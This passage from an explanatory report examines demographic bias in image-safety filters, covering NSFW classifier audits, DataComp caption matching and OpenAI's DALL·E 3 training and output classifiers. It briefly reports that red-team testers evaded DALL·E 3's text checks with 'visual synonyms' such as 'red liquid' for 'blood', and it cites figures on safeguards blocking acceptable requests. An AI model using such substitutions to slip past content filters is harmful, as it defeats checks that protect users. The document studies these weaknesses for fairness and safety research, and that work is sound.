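CLIP's tendency to give Black people non-human labels might lead one to expect the opposite result. This result doesn't necessarily mean that the filters serve people with darker skin better. A classifier that learned mostly from explicit pictures of light-skinned people might give lower scores to all pictures of people with darker skin, including explicit ones. It would then wrongly flag fewer harmless pictures of them but also miss more explicit ones.

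The distance filter had the highest rate for children, at 9.1% (68 of 745 pictures). Leu and colleagues write that LAION's classifier flagged children more often than any other age group, and that the distance filter flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often, but their table shows the reverse. Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or in nappies, so exposed skin may be one reason for the higher rates among children, though Leu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. The samples of people over 64 are too small to say much, since no errors in 223 pictures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3%.

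### Faces, sausages and doughnuts

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of an image trigger a flag. The maps colour each region by its influence on the result. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they used RISE, which covers random parts of an image, records how the score changes, and repeats this many times. If the score drops whenever RISE covers the face, the face appears red. For the convolutional network, they used Grad-CAM, which calculates each region's influence from the network's internal values.

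With LAION's classifier, the red area was on the face in almost every picture. In one photograph of a woman beside a man wearing much less, the score still depended mainly on the woman's face. Leu and colleagues conclude that women's faces were a stronger signal to the classifiers than men's naked torsos.

A likely explanation is that LAION's classifier learned a shortcut. If young women's faces appeared in most of the pornography in its training data but less often in the neutral pictures, they would have been a useful clue during training, even though a young woman's face doesn't make a picture explicit. The results by age fit this explanation. The classifier flagged 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29 but only nine of the 745 children, some of whom were presumably girls, so it doesn't seem to react to female faces of every age.

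Only the distance filter flagged pictures that showed just food. It flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, and for doughnuts the heat maps focused on the hole. In pictures of people eating, its score depended mostly on the food, while the convolutional network's score depended on the mouth and face. CLIP apparently places pictures of such foods close to some of the sexual concepts on the list, and the distance filter is not trained on example pictures, so it could not learn that a sausage is harmless.

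The heat maps in the paper are selected examples, so they don't establish how often each pattern occurs. A more direct test is to change one thing in a picture, as the Guardian did in *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), an investigation of commercial moderation tools. Gianluca Mauro, one of its two journalists, posed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's tool scored the picture below 22% for "raciness". The score was 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when the bra was only beside him. Wearing the bra covered skin, so the tool must have been reacting to something other than nudity. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer replied that the company's initial results did not suggest disproportionately more false positives for women.

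### What the error rates leave out

Leu and colleagues did not measure false negatives, the NSFW images that a classifier misses. They cite the lack of reliable collections of NSFW images and the ethical problems of downloading and keeping them. A classifier that flags nothing would have scored perfectly in their audit, so the results can't show which of the three is the best filter overall. *UnsafeBench* (2024) made it possible to count misses as well. Its researchers labelled 10,000 images from LAION-5B and Lexica, covering 11 kinds of unsafe content, and used them to test classifiers that included Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter.

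The demographic categories are crude. In the audit's data, annotators guessed gender and skin tone from a photograph and had only two options for each. The audit also left out every picture that showed women and men together, including many photographs of families, couples and workplaces.

The audit's threshold of 0.7 also differs from the 0.1 that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2.0. At 0.1, LAION's classifier would flag at least as many pictures of both women and men as it did in the audit, and probably many more. The gap between women and men could grow or shrink, depending on how many harmless pictures of each group score between 0.1 and 0.7. At the 0.98 used for version 2.1, the classifier would have flagged fewer pictures than in the audit.

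Despite their results, Leu and colleagues consider automatic filters necessary and say they don't want to discourage their use, but they want developers to reduce the disparities. LAION's classifier is still easy to use unchanged. NVIDIA's software documentation page *image.classifiers.nsfw* describes a ready-made component built on it.

### Do other tests find the same gap?

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and also found a gender bias, along with a bias related to artistic style.

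Tests on generated pictures are harder to interpret, because the generator has biases too. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), which introduced the GCC annotations, reports the results of applying the distance filter to pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from GCC captions. Women appeared in 35% of the original photographs but accounted for 52% of the unsafe labels. These figures don't give the filter's error rates, because some of the flagged pictures may have been explicit, and Stable Diffusion may have generated women more often than they appeared in the photographs.

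Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, examined 40,904 pictures from a Google image generator. They set a filter for sexual content to block the 5% of pictures with the highest scores. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the filter blocked 4.8% of pictures of feminine-looking people and 3.1% of pictures of masculine-looking people. When the prompt specified a gender, the rates were almost equal, at 3.6% and 3.7%. Part of the first gap may therefore come from how the generator draws women when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

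The filter blocked 1.2% of images of women and 2.4% of images of men when the prompts differed only in gender, such as a female or male doctor in an office. Hao and colleagues count this as parity, although the men's rate was twice as high. They recommend that developers choose filters based on both how many explicit images they block and how equally they treat different groups.

*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, April 2026) comes closest to repeating the audit with newer models. It used the same annotated part of GCC to test vision-language models, which examine an image and give a decision with a written reason. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. This weakens the idea that the pictures of women in GCC are simply more revealing, since that should have pushed every model toward removing more of them. The evidence isn't conclusive,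 because a general moderation model may also remove pictures for reasons other than sexual content. Reasoning before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

A developer can avoid the bias of LAION's classifier by choosing another model, but has to measure that model's bias too. No one seems to have published a version of LAION's classifier that reduces the gap without missing more explicit images.

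The problem also affects research on image generators. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a 2018 NSFW detector to measure how often generators sexualise people of different genders and races. If the detector flags women more readily than men, it will exaggerate the gender difference. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) warns that such classifiers may disproportionately flag certain identities or bodies, so it also measures how much skin is visible.

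### Violence filters remain untested

There appears to be no published audit of how often violence classifiers wrongly flag harmless pictures by gender, skin tone and age. The results for NSFW classifiers may not apply to them. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, prompts for sexual content produced more feminine-looking people, and prompts for violence produced more masculine-looking ones. If training data for violence filters has the same imbalance, a filter could learn to treat men's faces as a sign of violence. OpenAI's caption counts for DALL·E 2 can't show whether this happens, because they combine the effects of its violence and sexual content filters.

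Some evidence hints that race and age could matter. When Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP label portraits, it gave crime-related labels to about 18% of people under 20 and about 12% of those between 20 and 60. Across racial groups, the share ranged from 1.3% to 24.9%. A violence filter built on CLIP could pick up these associations.

AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes the group's 2020 finding that Google's image-labelling service called a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". The service labelled it an "electronic device" in a light-skinned hand, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (2020). Google apologised, but said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. One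 pair of pictures can't establish which group suffers more errors, and Google's reply included no error rates.

Other papers study related questions. *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images* (2017) found that perceived violence in protest photographs differed by the gender and race of the people shown, though the protests themselves may also have differed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared two newer safety classifiers with raters from different demographic groups. This comparison tests which groups' judgements a classifier matches, but doesn't test whether it wrongly flags pictures of some groups more often than others.

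Violence filters may also miss some kinds of violence against women. Tranchese (2026), in *What counts as harm?*, tested commercial moderation tools on 100 thumbnails from pornography. The tools could tag weapons or blood as violent, but not strangulation, gagging or restraint. The sample is small and has no comparison with violence against men, but it shows how much a filter's errors depend on how its developers define violence.

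Google's report on *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a classifier for sexual, dangerous and violent images, gives error rates for each type of content but none by gender, skin tone or age. On Google's test set, the classifier caught 90.4% of the violent images, and 80.3% of the images it flagged as violent were violent. Google varied attributes such as gender in the prompts for its synthetic training images, so it could probably have produced a test set for each group in the same way.

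## DataComp: how a caption-matching filter removes some groups more than others

Caption matching keeps an image if CLIP scores the caption as a close enough match. Unlike violence and nudity filters, it isn't designed to find harmful pictures, but it removed far more images from LAION's datasets than any NSFW filter did. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested caption matching on part of a public dataset and found that it kept pictures of men more often than pictures of women, and English captions more often than captions in other languages.

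### The cut-offs

LAION set the cosine similarity cut-off at 0.3 for LAION-400M and at 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. For captions in other languages, Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual version of CLIP and a cut-off of 0.26.

These numbers mean little on their own, because different versions of CLIP give different scores. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. This works out to a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32, the small CLIP model that LAION used, and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

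DataComp is a contest in choosing training data. The organisers fix the model, the training code and the amount of computation, and the entrants decide which images to train on. Most entrants choose from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web.

An NSFW filter had already removed about 19% of the pairs from CommonPool. The filter's image classifier used CLIP embeddings and was trained on the same examples as LAION's NSFW classifier, which wrongly flags images of women far more often than images of men. CommonPool may therefore have lost more images of women than of men before the caption-matching filter was applied.

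Stability AI could only apply its nudity filter to pictures that had passed LAION's caption matching, so any group that lost images in caption matching had fewer left when the nudity filter was applied.

### How the audit labelled people

Hong and colleagues applied the DataComp version of the filter, with ViT-L/14, to a random 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, and it kept 3.84 million. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. Nobody had recorded who appears in the images, so they had to infer ("impute") it.

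| Attribute | How the researchers inferred it | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | Amazon's face analysis service, Rekognition | 11,000 images with exactly one detected face |
| Gender and race | The most similar faces in a set of labelled portraits | The same 11,000 images |
| Identity terms | A search for words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim" | Captions |
| Language | Language-detection software | 100,000 captions |
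| Region | The country ending of the web address | All 12.8 million pairs |
| Region | The location of the server | 1 million pairs |

The second method for faces uses the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people who reported their own gender and race. It embeds each web face with CLIP, finds the closest portraits (seven for gender and five for race), and gives the face the most common label among them. On 160 portraits set aside for testing, the gender label was always right. The race label was right 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for Latino women.

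Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy on web images, since web snapshots are harder to classify than research portraits. The two methods agreed on gender for 95.4% of 5,514 web faces, but the researchers included only faces whose seven closest portraits all had the same gender. The method also relies on CLIP, the model under test. Hong and colleagues therefore treat its labels as a record of how CLIP groups faces, and they caution that none of their labels establish anyone's actual identity.

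The regional labels are rough too. A Kenyan newspaper that rents a server in Virginia would count as American.

### Women and men

Rekognition labelled 42.1% more images male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. The pass rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher for images labelled male than for those labelled female.

Hong and colleagues don't state the two pass rates in their text, but these figures are enough to work them out. Let m be the pass rate for images labelled male and f the rate for those labelled female. There were 1.421 male images for every female one before filtering and 1.639 after it, so

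m / f = 1.639 / 1.421 ≈ 1.15

If m is about 15% higher than f, and this difference equals 3.8 points, then f is about 25% and m about 29%.

The female share of these images fell from 41% to 38%. The ratio of women to men dropped by 13%, compared with about 9% for the DALL·E 2 filters, judging by OpenAI's caption counts. So a caption-matching filter that wasn't designed to target people changed the gender balance at least as much as filters for violence and sex.

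With 11,000 images, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was smaller with the second labelling method, where the filter kept 847 of 3,070 faces labelled male (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 labelled female (24.9%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty.

The gender gap reverses with age, which the averages don't show. Among people who looked younger than 20, the filter kept girls more often than boys. Above that age, it kept men more often, including men in their sixties. LAION's NSFW classifier makes most of its mistakes on people aged 15 to 29, and mostly on women. A dataset that goes through both filters could therefore lose young women to the NSFW classifier and older women to the caption-matching filter.

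### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification. A group that has few images to begin with also loses a larger share of them, so the filter makes an existing imbalance worse. The effect on any group follows from

share after filtering = share before filtering × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)

Language is the clearest case. English made up 35.5% of the captions and had a pass rate of 48%, against 30% overall. Its share after filtering would be

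35.5% × (48 / 30) ≈ 57%

Captions in languages other than English must have passed only about 20% of the time, taken together, for the overall rate to be 30%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates after English, and rarer languages generally had lower ones. This is unsurprising because the model learned from English captions.

Hong and colleagues argue that the finding also casts doubt on LAION's multilingual dataset. This seems too strong, because LAION filtered those captions with a multilingual CLIP. That model may have its own biases, but the audit didn't test it.

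The results by region look similar. Most of the country-code domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western, and pages on servers in Western countries passed more often. Among English captions alone, the gap was smaller and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Language therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between regions.

Captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms. By comparison, captions that mentioned a woman or women passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. (This does not contradict the results for faces. A caption that mentions a woman is usually in English and describes what is in the picture, and both help it pass.)

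Race doesn't fit the pattern of the filter keeping the most common group most often. White faces were the largest group, with 66.8% of the images, but the filter kept them less often than Latino or Black faces. Only Asian faces had a lower pass rate. The rate was highest for Black men, at 35%, compared with 29% for Black women.

Hong and colleagues don't explain this result. Some of it may be labelling error, since their method often misjudged Latino women, or the pictures of each group may come from different kinds of sources. For example, if a larger share of the pictures of Black men are news or sports photographs with a name in the caption, those pictures would match their captions better than a typical holiday photo does.

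### Whether CLIP or the captions are to blame

These gaps could arise because CLIP gives some good captions a lower score based on who is in the picture, or because some groups' pictures have worse captions. Hong and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. If a group's images come from websites with better alt-text, the description that screen readers read aloud, even an unbiased filter would keep more of them.

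Captions clearly have a large effect on which images pass the filter. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. They describe their pictures carefully because customers search for them by text. Many other sites use a file name or a string of search terms as the caption. A group that rarely appears in stock photographs would therefore have more of its images removed, regardless of what CLIP had learned about people.

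CLIP itself can also score a false caption above an accurate one. Birhane and colleagues scored two captions for Barack Obama's official portrait. One accurately called him a former president and scored below 0.3, so LAION-400M's filter would have rejected it. The other called him an illegal president born in Kenya and scored above 0.3. As with their astronaut example, they went looking for such cases, but they report that they were easy to find.

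Hong and colleagues looked for stereotypes on a larger scale by comparing captions that paired common words with a man and with a woman. Captions with words such as "queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned a woman, while those with words such as "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often when they mentioned a man. They read this as a sign that the filter rewards stereotypes. It could be, but they listed only the 20 largest gaps in each direction, and with samples as small as 100 captions, some large gaps will arise by chance.

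A cleaner experiment would hold caption quality constant. It would compare the scores of matched photographs of women and men doing the same job, with captions that differ only in the gendered word. Hong and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work. They argue that the disparities matter whatever their cause, because a generator that uses the filtered data is trained on fewer pictures of the excluded groups.

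### Sexual content that passed both filters

Caption matching doesn't make a dataset safe, and wasn't designed to. Hong and colleagues used a service from the internet company Cloudflare to categorise the source websites of about 400,000 CommonPool pairs. They found 4,104 pairs that had passed the NSFW filter but came from sites in Cloudflare's NSFW categories, which include pornography, violence and extremism. Caption matching then kept 1,038 of them, or 25%, only slightly less than the average for all pairs.

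A page on such a site can be harmless, so the researchers read the captions. They found 211 with sexually explicit text, of which 11 (5%) passed caption matching. The filter removed the other 200 by accident, perhaps because they were strings of search terms that described no particular picture.

This may also help explain the low pass rates for LGBTQ+ terms. Pornographic sites use words such as "lesbian" heavily, and if their captions usually fail, they lower the average pass rate for captions containing those words. An easy check would be to recalculate the pass rates for these terms without pornographic sites, but the audit doesn't report those figures.

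A rate of 11 explicit captions in 400,000 would mean about 350,000 across all 12.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues give a range of 250,000 to 450,000, but a count of only 11 is compatible with anything from about 180,000 to 630,000. The real total could be higher still, since they read only English captions from sites that Cloudflare had already flagged and did not look at the images.

Birhane and colleagues had reported a similar problem in LAION-400M three years earlier. They found 34,516 captions containing "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. About a third of these, 11,782 in all, also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult" in the caption or web address. LAION's NSFW tag, which also relied on CLIP, marked only 164 of the 11,782 pairs as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be.

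Birhane and colleagues conclude that the tag was unreliable, but their own search may have been unreliable too. They describe it as a simple check for whether the terms occur. If it counted parts of longer words, "hot" would match every web address containing "photo" or "hotel". The sexual images they saw in the search results are stronger evidence than these percentages.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION's next dataset, LAION-5B, only for academic research and advised against deploying models trained on it without first investigating their biases. Their paper lists Stable Diffusion among the projects that had used the data.

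### What the filter improves

Dataset builders accept these side effects because the filter works well for its intended purpose. The best dataset that Gadre and colleagues made from CommonPool contains only 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs. A CLIP model trained on it reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 6.9 percentage points more than one trained on the whole pool with the same amount of computation, and 3.7 points more than OpenAI's original CLIP model of the same size. These gains aren't due to caption matching alone, because the dataset was also selected with a second filter.

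Hong and colleagues object that judging a filter by ImageNet accuracy is a choice about what to value. Developers tune the filter's cut-off to improve that accuracy, but ImageNet tests object recognition, so it doesn't measure which groups of people the filter removed.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the gains and losses directly. They trained one model on 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP and another on 5 billion chosen at random. Both models saw 30 billion examples during training, with repeats.

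| Error rate | Random pairs | Pairs selected by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests, such as ImageNet (average) | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| Tests of cultural diversity (average) | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| Guessing the country where a photo of an object was taken | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Recognising objects in the poorest households | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| Recognising objects in the richest households | 34.3% | 37.8% |

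The filter improved results slightly on the standard tests but worsened them much more on the cultural ones. Since both datasets were in English, the loss can't come from removing other languages. CLIP's biases can't be the whole explanation either, because a different filter that Google trained on multilingual web data did even worse on the cultural tests, with an average error of 61.8%.

Performance fell mostly on guessing where a picture came from. It fell only slightly on recognising household objects, and more for rich households than for poor ones, which is the opposite of what exclusion amplification would suggest.

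Wang and colleagues also had each model label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female". The choices were 31 percentage points away from an even split with random training pairs, but only 14 points away with pairs selected by CLIP. This is surprising because the audit of CommonPool found that caption matching increased the male surplus. The two studies used different data and measured different things, but the result suggests that counting faces is an unreliable way to predict a model's behaviour.

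*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), a broader comparison of 194 CLIP-type models, also found mixed results. It measured each model's accuracy on the group that model handled worst. In one test, the models had to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the worst group was usually blond men, who are rare in the data. In the other, they had to tell city cars from country cars in artificial images of cars pasted onto backgrounds. Some backgrounds were misleading, such as a city behind a pickup truck.

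Sarridis and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training data can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group by up to 25 points. Selection may account for less of that gain, because the figure compares the averages of two groups of models that also differ in design. For DataComp itself, the scores hardly differed. Models trained on its filtered dataset scored 81.1% on hair and 62.0% on cars, while those trained on the full CommonPool scored 82.1% and 60.8%.

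Even in that comparison, some of the supposedly unfiltered models may have been trained on filtered data. The CommonPool models averaged 74.7% on ImageNet, but the results of Gadre and colleagues imply 72.3% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

### Attempts at fairer selection

One remedy is to show the model scarce data more often. Wang and colleagues took seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, that together made up 0.8% of their unfiltered data, and raised each to 1% of the training examples. For a model trained on all 100 billion pairs, the average error in matching pictures with captions in these languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%, but the average error on the standard tests rose from 26.9% to 27.6%.

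This resembles the reweighting that OpenAI used for DALL·E 2, and it has the same weakness, which is that repeating examples doesn't add variety to the data. For Swahili, the error in finding the right caption for a picture fell from 79.5% to 65.8%. Maori started at 0.001% of the data, so each Maori example appeared in training about a thousand times as often as before, but the model still failed to find the right picture for a Maori caption 96% of the time.

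Another option is to change the filter. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) studies models that select their own training data, and warns that they tend to pick examples that confirm what they have already learned. The paper counters this by mixing the data, and suggests filtering different subgroups at different levels to preserve diversity.

With CommonPool, a developer could keep the best-matching 30% of captions in each language instead of the best 30% overall. English would then stay at 35.5% of the captions instead of rising to 57%. But more captions that match their images badly would get through in languages where good ones are scarce, or where CLIP can't recognise them.

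Doing the same for gender or race would be much harder. Software can easily detect a caption's language, but to label gender or race, a developer would have to run face analysis on billions of photographs of strangers and then trust labels that the audit's researchers treat with caution. Measuring pass rates on a sample, as they did, needs far fewer labels. Hong and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new filter measure its pass rates this way and justify what the filter counts as good data.

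## DALL·E 3: looser training filters and a CLIP classifier on outputs

OpenAI knew from its work on DALL·E 2 that its training filters had removed more pictures of women than of men. In October 2023, when it added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, it reported loosening those filters. It also described a new output filter, a classifier built on CLIP that checked every finished picture for sexual content.

### What changed in the training filters

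According to the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added more specific filters for categories it considered particularly important, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. Together, the filters were still meant to remove the most explicit material, including graphic violence and some hate symbols.

A broad filter for sexual content needs a cutoff somewhere between swimwear, underwear and nudity, and many harmless pictures fall close to it. A filter for hardcore pornography can be strict without removing many holiday photographs, because few of them look like pornography. OpenAI doesn't mention a narrower filter for violence, so the training data for DALL·E 3 may have contained more violent pictures than before.

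OpenAI writes in the card that it "lowered the threshold" on the broad filters, which is confusing. Lowering a threshold normally removes more images, but OpenAI adds that the change made the filters less selective and the dataset larger, so the filters must have removed fewer. Perhaps OpenAI used "threshold" loosely to mean strictness, or perhaps the filters scored how safe each image was and removed those with low scores.

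OpenAI says it made the change to get more training data and reduce bias against generating women. The gain in data was probably small, because the DALL·E 2 filters had removed about 5% of the images, and dropping them altogether would have enlarged that dataset by only about 5%. The effect on women could have been larger, because the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. Undoing them completely would have raised those frequencies by about 16% and 6%. OpenAI published no such figures for DALL·E 3, whose training data may have been quite different.

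A looser filter restores pictures to the training data that a stricter one would have removed, which the reweighting OpenAI used for DALL·E 2 does not do. But some of these are pictures the developer wanted to keep out. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce "racy" images, its term for pictures that may contain nudity or sexual content.

Checking the text of the prompt catches only some of these. Testers got around the text checks by using what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood". A classifier applied to the finished image doesn't depend on the wording of the request.

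### Labels from prompts, and how OpenAI cleaned them

The classifier for racy images consists of a frozen CLIP image encoder and a small model that turns CLIP's output into a score. OpenAI doesn't say which version of CLIP or what kind of small model it used.

Most of the work went into the training labels. OpenAI first ran users' prompts through a text-moderation service and gave each generated image the label of its prompt. Nobody has to look at the images with this method, but it can label a harmless picture unsafe because of its prompt. It probably also labelled some suggestive pictures safe, since the early model occasionally produced them for innocent prompts, including one about a person enjoying a picnic in a park.

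To correct the labels, OpenAI used a Microsoft image-moderation service that scores how likely each image is to be racy. The service also makes a yes-or-no decision, but OpenAI found this unreliable and chose its own cut-off score. To set it, OpenAI ranked the images within each group, racy and non-racy, by Microsoft's score, and people checked 1,024 images sampled evenly from the ranking. OpenAI then used the cut-off to relabel the whole dataset.

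This method can pass Microsoft's errors on to OpenAI's classifier. In the Guardian's tests, Microsoft's moderation tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a picture of two men 14%. Microsoft disputed that the tool was biased. If the service OpenAI used had the same tendency, no single cut-off could have fixed it, because a cut-off high enough to avoid wrongly flagging pictures of women would have missed racy pictures of men. OpenAI reports no error rates by gender for its classifier, so it isn't clear whether the problem carried over.

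### Why small offensive areas got through

The early classifier missed nearly all pictures that were harmless except for one small area, partly because it processed only a square crop from the middle of each picture. For a picture of 1,600 × 900 pixels, that crop covers 56% of the area and leaves out both sides.

CLIP can also overlook things inside the crop. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* with photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. CLIP had to choose one of four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something unrelated. One of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32, correctly chose "both" for 62.9% of the photographs with the object on the furniture, where it is usually near the centre, but for only 31.9% of those with the object beside or under the furniture. The larger ViT-L/14 did better, but its accuracy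 also dropped, from 94.2% to 76.7%.

CLIP models still did worse when an object was near the edge in artificial images that kept its size constant. They did better with larger objects. Chew and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder's last step, which combines information from all parts of the picture into one embedding. The network's representations of individual regions contained information about the object, but little of it reached the embedding. The researchers tested everyday objects such as pots and toy dogs, so the effect could be larger or smaller for offensive content.

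OpenAI's remedy was to make training pictures in which only a small area was offensive:

1. It took 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless images. Some labels might still have been wrong, so it chose images that an existing classifier scored very high or very low.
2. In each harmless image, it replaced a randomly placed area, 20% of the picture, with a racy image. The result counted as racy.
3. It made a second copy of the harmless image and filled the same area with another harmless image. The result counted as harmless.

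The third step makes the two versions differ only in what the rectangle contains. Without it, every picture with a pasted rectangle would have been racy, and the classifier could have learned to detect rectangles.

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) had already pasted part of one training image into another to improve ordinary image classifiers. It mixed the labels in proportion to area, so a picture of a cat with a dog pasted over 20% of it would be labeled 80% cat and 20% dog. A safety filter needs a different rule, because a picture with pornography in one corner is unacceptable however harmless the rest is.

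A fifth of the picture is still a fairly large area, equal to a square about 100 pixels wide in a square image 224 pixels wide. The method may therefore help less with a detail that covers only 2% of a picture.

The last change was to check three crops along the picture's longer side instead of one. GLIDE's people filter had also checked three crops, but it averaged their embeddings. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI scored each crop separately and kept the highest score. If the crops score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their average is 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, the picture would be blocked using the highest score but not the average.

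### Test results

OpenAI tested the classifier on three sets of images. The first, "eval1", is a general test with racy and harmless images. The second, "alpha", presumably comes from the early model's trial with a small group of users. The third contains 64 racy images, many with only a small offensive area. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Version of the classifier | General test: racy images caught | General test: harmless images flagged | Alpha set: racy images caught | Caught out of 64 hard images |
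|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1 (1.6%) |
| The same, with three crops | 88.9% | 22.3% | 77.6% | 2 (3.1%) |
| Better training settings, one crop | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 7 (10.9%) |
| Plus cleaned labels | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 24 (37.5%) |
| Plus more cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 31 (48.4%) |
| Plus cut-and-paste images | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 41 (64.1%) |
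| Plus three crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 50 (78.1%) |

Of the three changes, cleaning the labels helped most with the hard images, adding 17 to the number caught. The cut-and-paste images added 10 and the three crops another 9. The extra crops had added only one with the original classifier, since cropping to the right part of a picture doesn't help much if the classifier can't recognise what is there.

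The rise from 1.6% to 78.1% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the 64 images, but the old classifier caught only one of them, so they look like a collection of its known failures. Almost any new classifier would do better on such a set. With so few images, the final detection rate for pictures of this kind could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%.

Using three crops changed neither figure on the general test. This is odd, because taking the highest of three scores can only increase the number of flagged images, and would normally add at least a few false alarms. The test images were most likely square, which would make all three crops identical. If so, the test doesn't measure how many harmless wide or tall images the extra crops block.

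### How misses and false alarms could fall together

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error, flagging harmless images or missing racy ones, but increases the other, because the two groups' scores overlap. OpenAI's changes moved the scores further apart, so fewer images fell in the overlap.

Some harmless pictures in the training data were labeled racy, which led the classifier to raise false alarms. Any racy pictures labeled harmless would have led it to miss similar ones. Correcting both kinds of label reduced false alarms on the general test from 16.9% to 9.6% and raised detection on the alpha set from 83.0% to 89.8%.

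OpenAI also reports the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen racy image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Before the final change to three crops, the AUC had risen from 88.9% to 95.6% on the general test and from 63.7% to 85.1% on the alpha set. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the alpha set, but the higher AUC suggests that the classifier caught more racy images there by distinguishing them better from harmless ones, not just by flagging more of everything.

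On the general test, the final classifier caught 88.1% of racy images while flagging 10.4% of harmless ones. By a rough calculation, raising the original classifier's threshold to match that false-positive rate would have cut its detection rate to about 77%, assuming the scores for racy and harmless images follow bell curves of the same width. The final classifier still caught slightly fewer racy images on this test than the original had at its original threshold, so detection improved only on the other two test sets.

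Flagging one harmless picture in ten would be a lot for a product that checks every image. The test may contain more borderline pictures than ordinary users produce, and OpenAI doesn't say which threshold it used in the product.

### A second attempt at a flagged picture

When a classifier detected a racy image, the system could send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 and use the same classifier to steer the second attempt, so the user could still get a picture. This technique, called classifier guidance, calculates at each step of generation which small changes would lower the classifier's score and shifts the unfinished image in that direction. OpenAI intended it mainly for innocent prompts that produced suggestive images, a problem it noticed most in images of women.

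OpenAI tested the complete system on prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, and 0.7% of them produced one. It gives no rate for the early version. OpenAI used output classifiers to judge the results. If the classifier that steered the pictures also scored the results, the true rate may be higher, because steering lowers that classifier's score even when a person would find the picture just as suggestive.

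### No comparable figures for violence

OpenAI published no such results for violence. Its internal evaluations covered racy images, public figures and the demographics of the people in pictures. The card says that OpenAI built image classifiers to block some outputs, but not whether any of them were meant to detect violence. The lack of results is a large gap because OpenAI had also loosened the training filter for violent images.

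Outside evidence about what the product refused is limited. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists' experiences with image generators, collected 2,092 DALL·E 3 prompts, of which the system rejected 401, or 19%. "Police" and "cop" were among the words most strongly associated with rejection, while "officer" was associated with acceptance. This suggests that wording mattered a good deal, at least for this group of users. The rejections are weak evidence about the image classifiers, because a text check may have stopped these prompts before DALL·E 3 generated an image.

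OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures for violent, abusive or hateful images from a generator newer than DALL·E 3. In a test based on 1,266 examples from human testers, the system avoided breaking the rules 91.4% of the time and fulfilled 91.7% of the acceptable requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse requests, the first figure rose to 95.2% and the second fell to 79.5%. Similar figures for DALL·E 3 would have shown how many harmless requests its safeguards blocked. Outsiders can no longer measure this through OpenAI's API, because the company removed DALL·E 3 from it on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck.

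### Who DALL·E 3 drew by default

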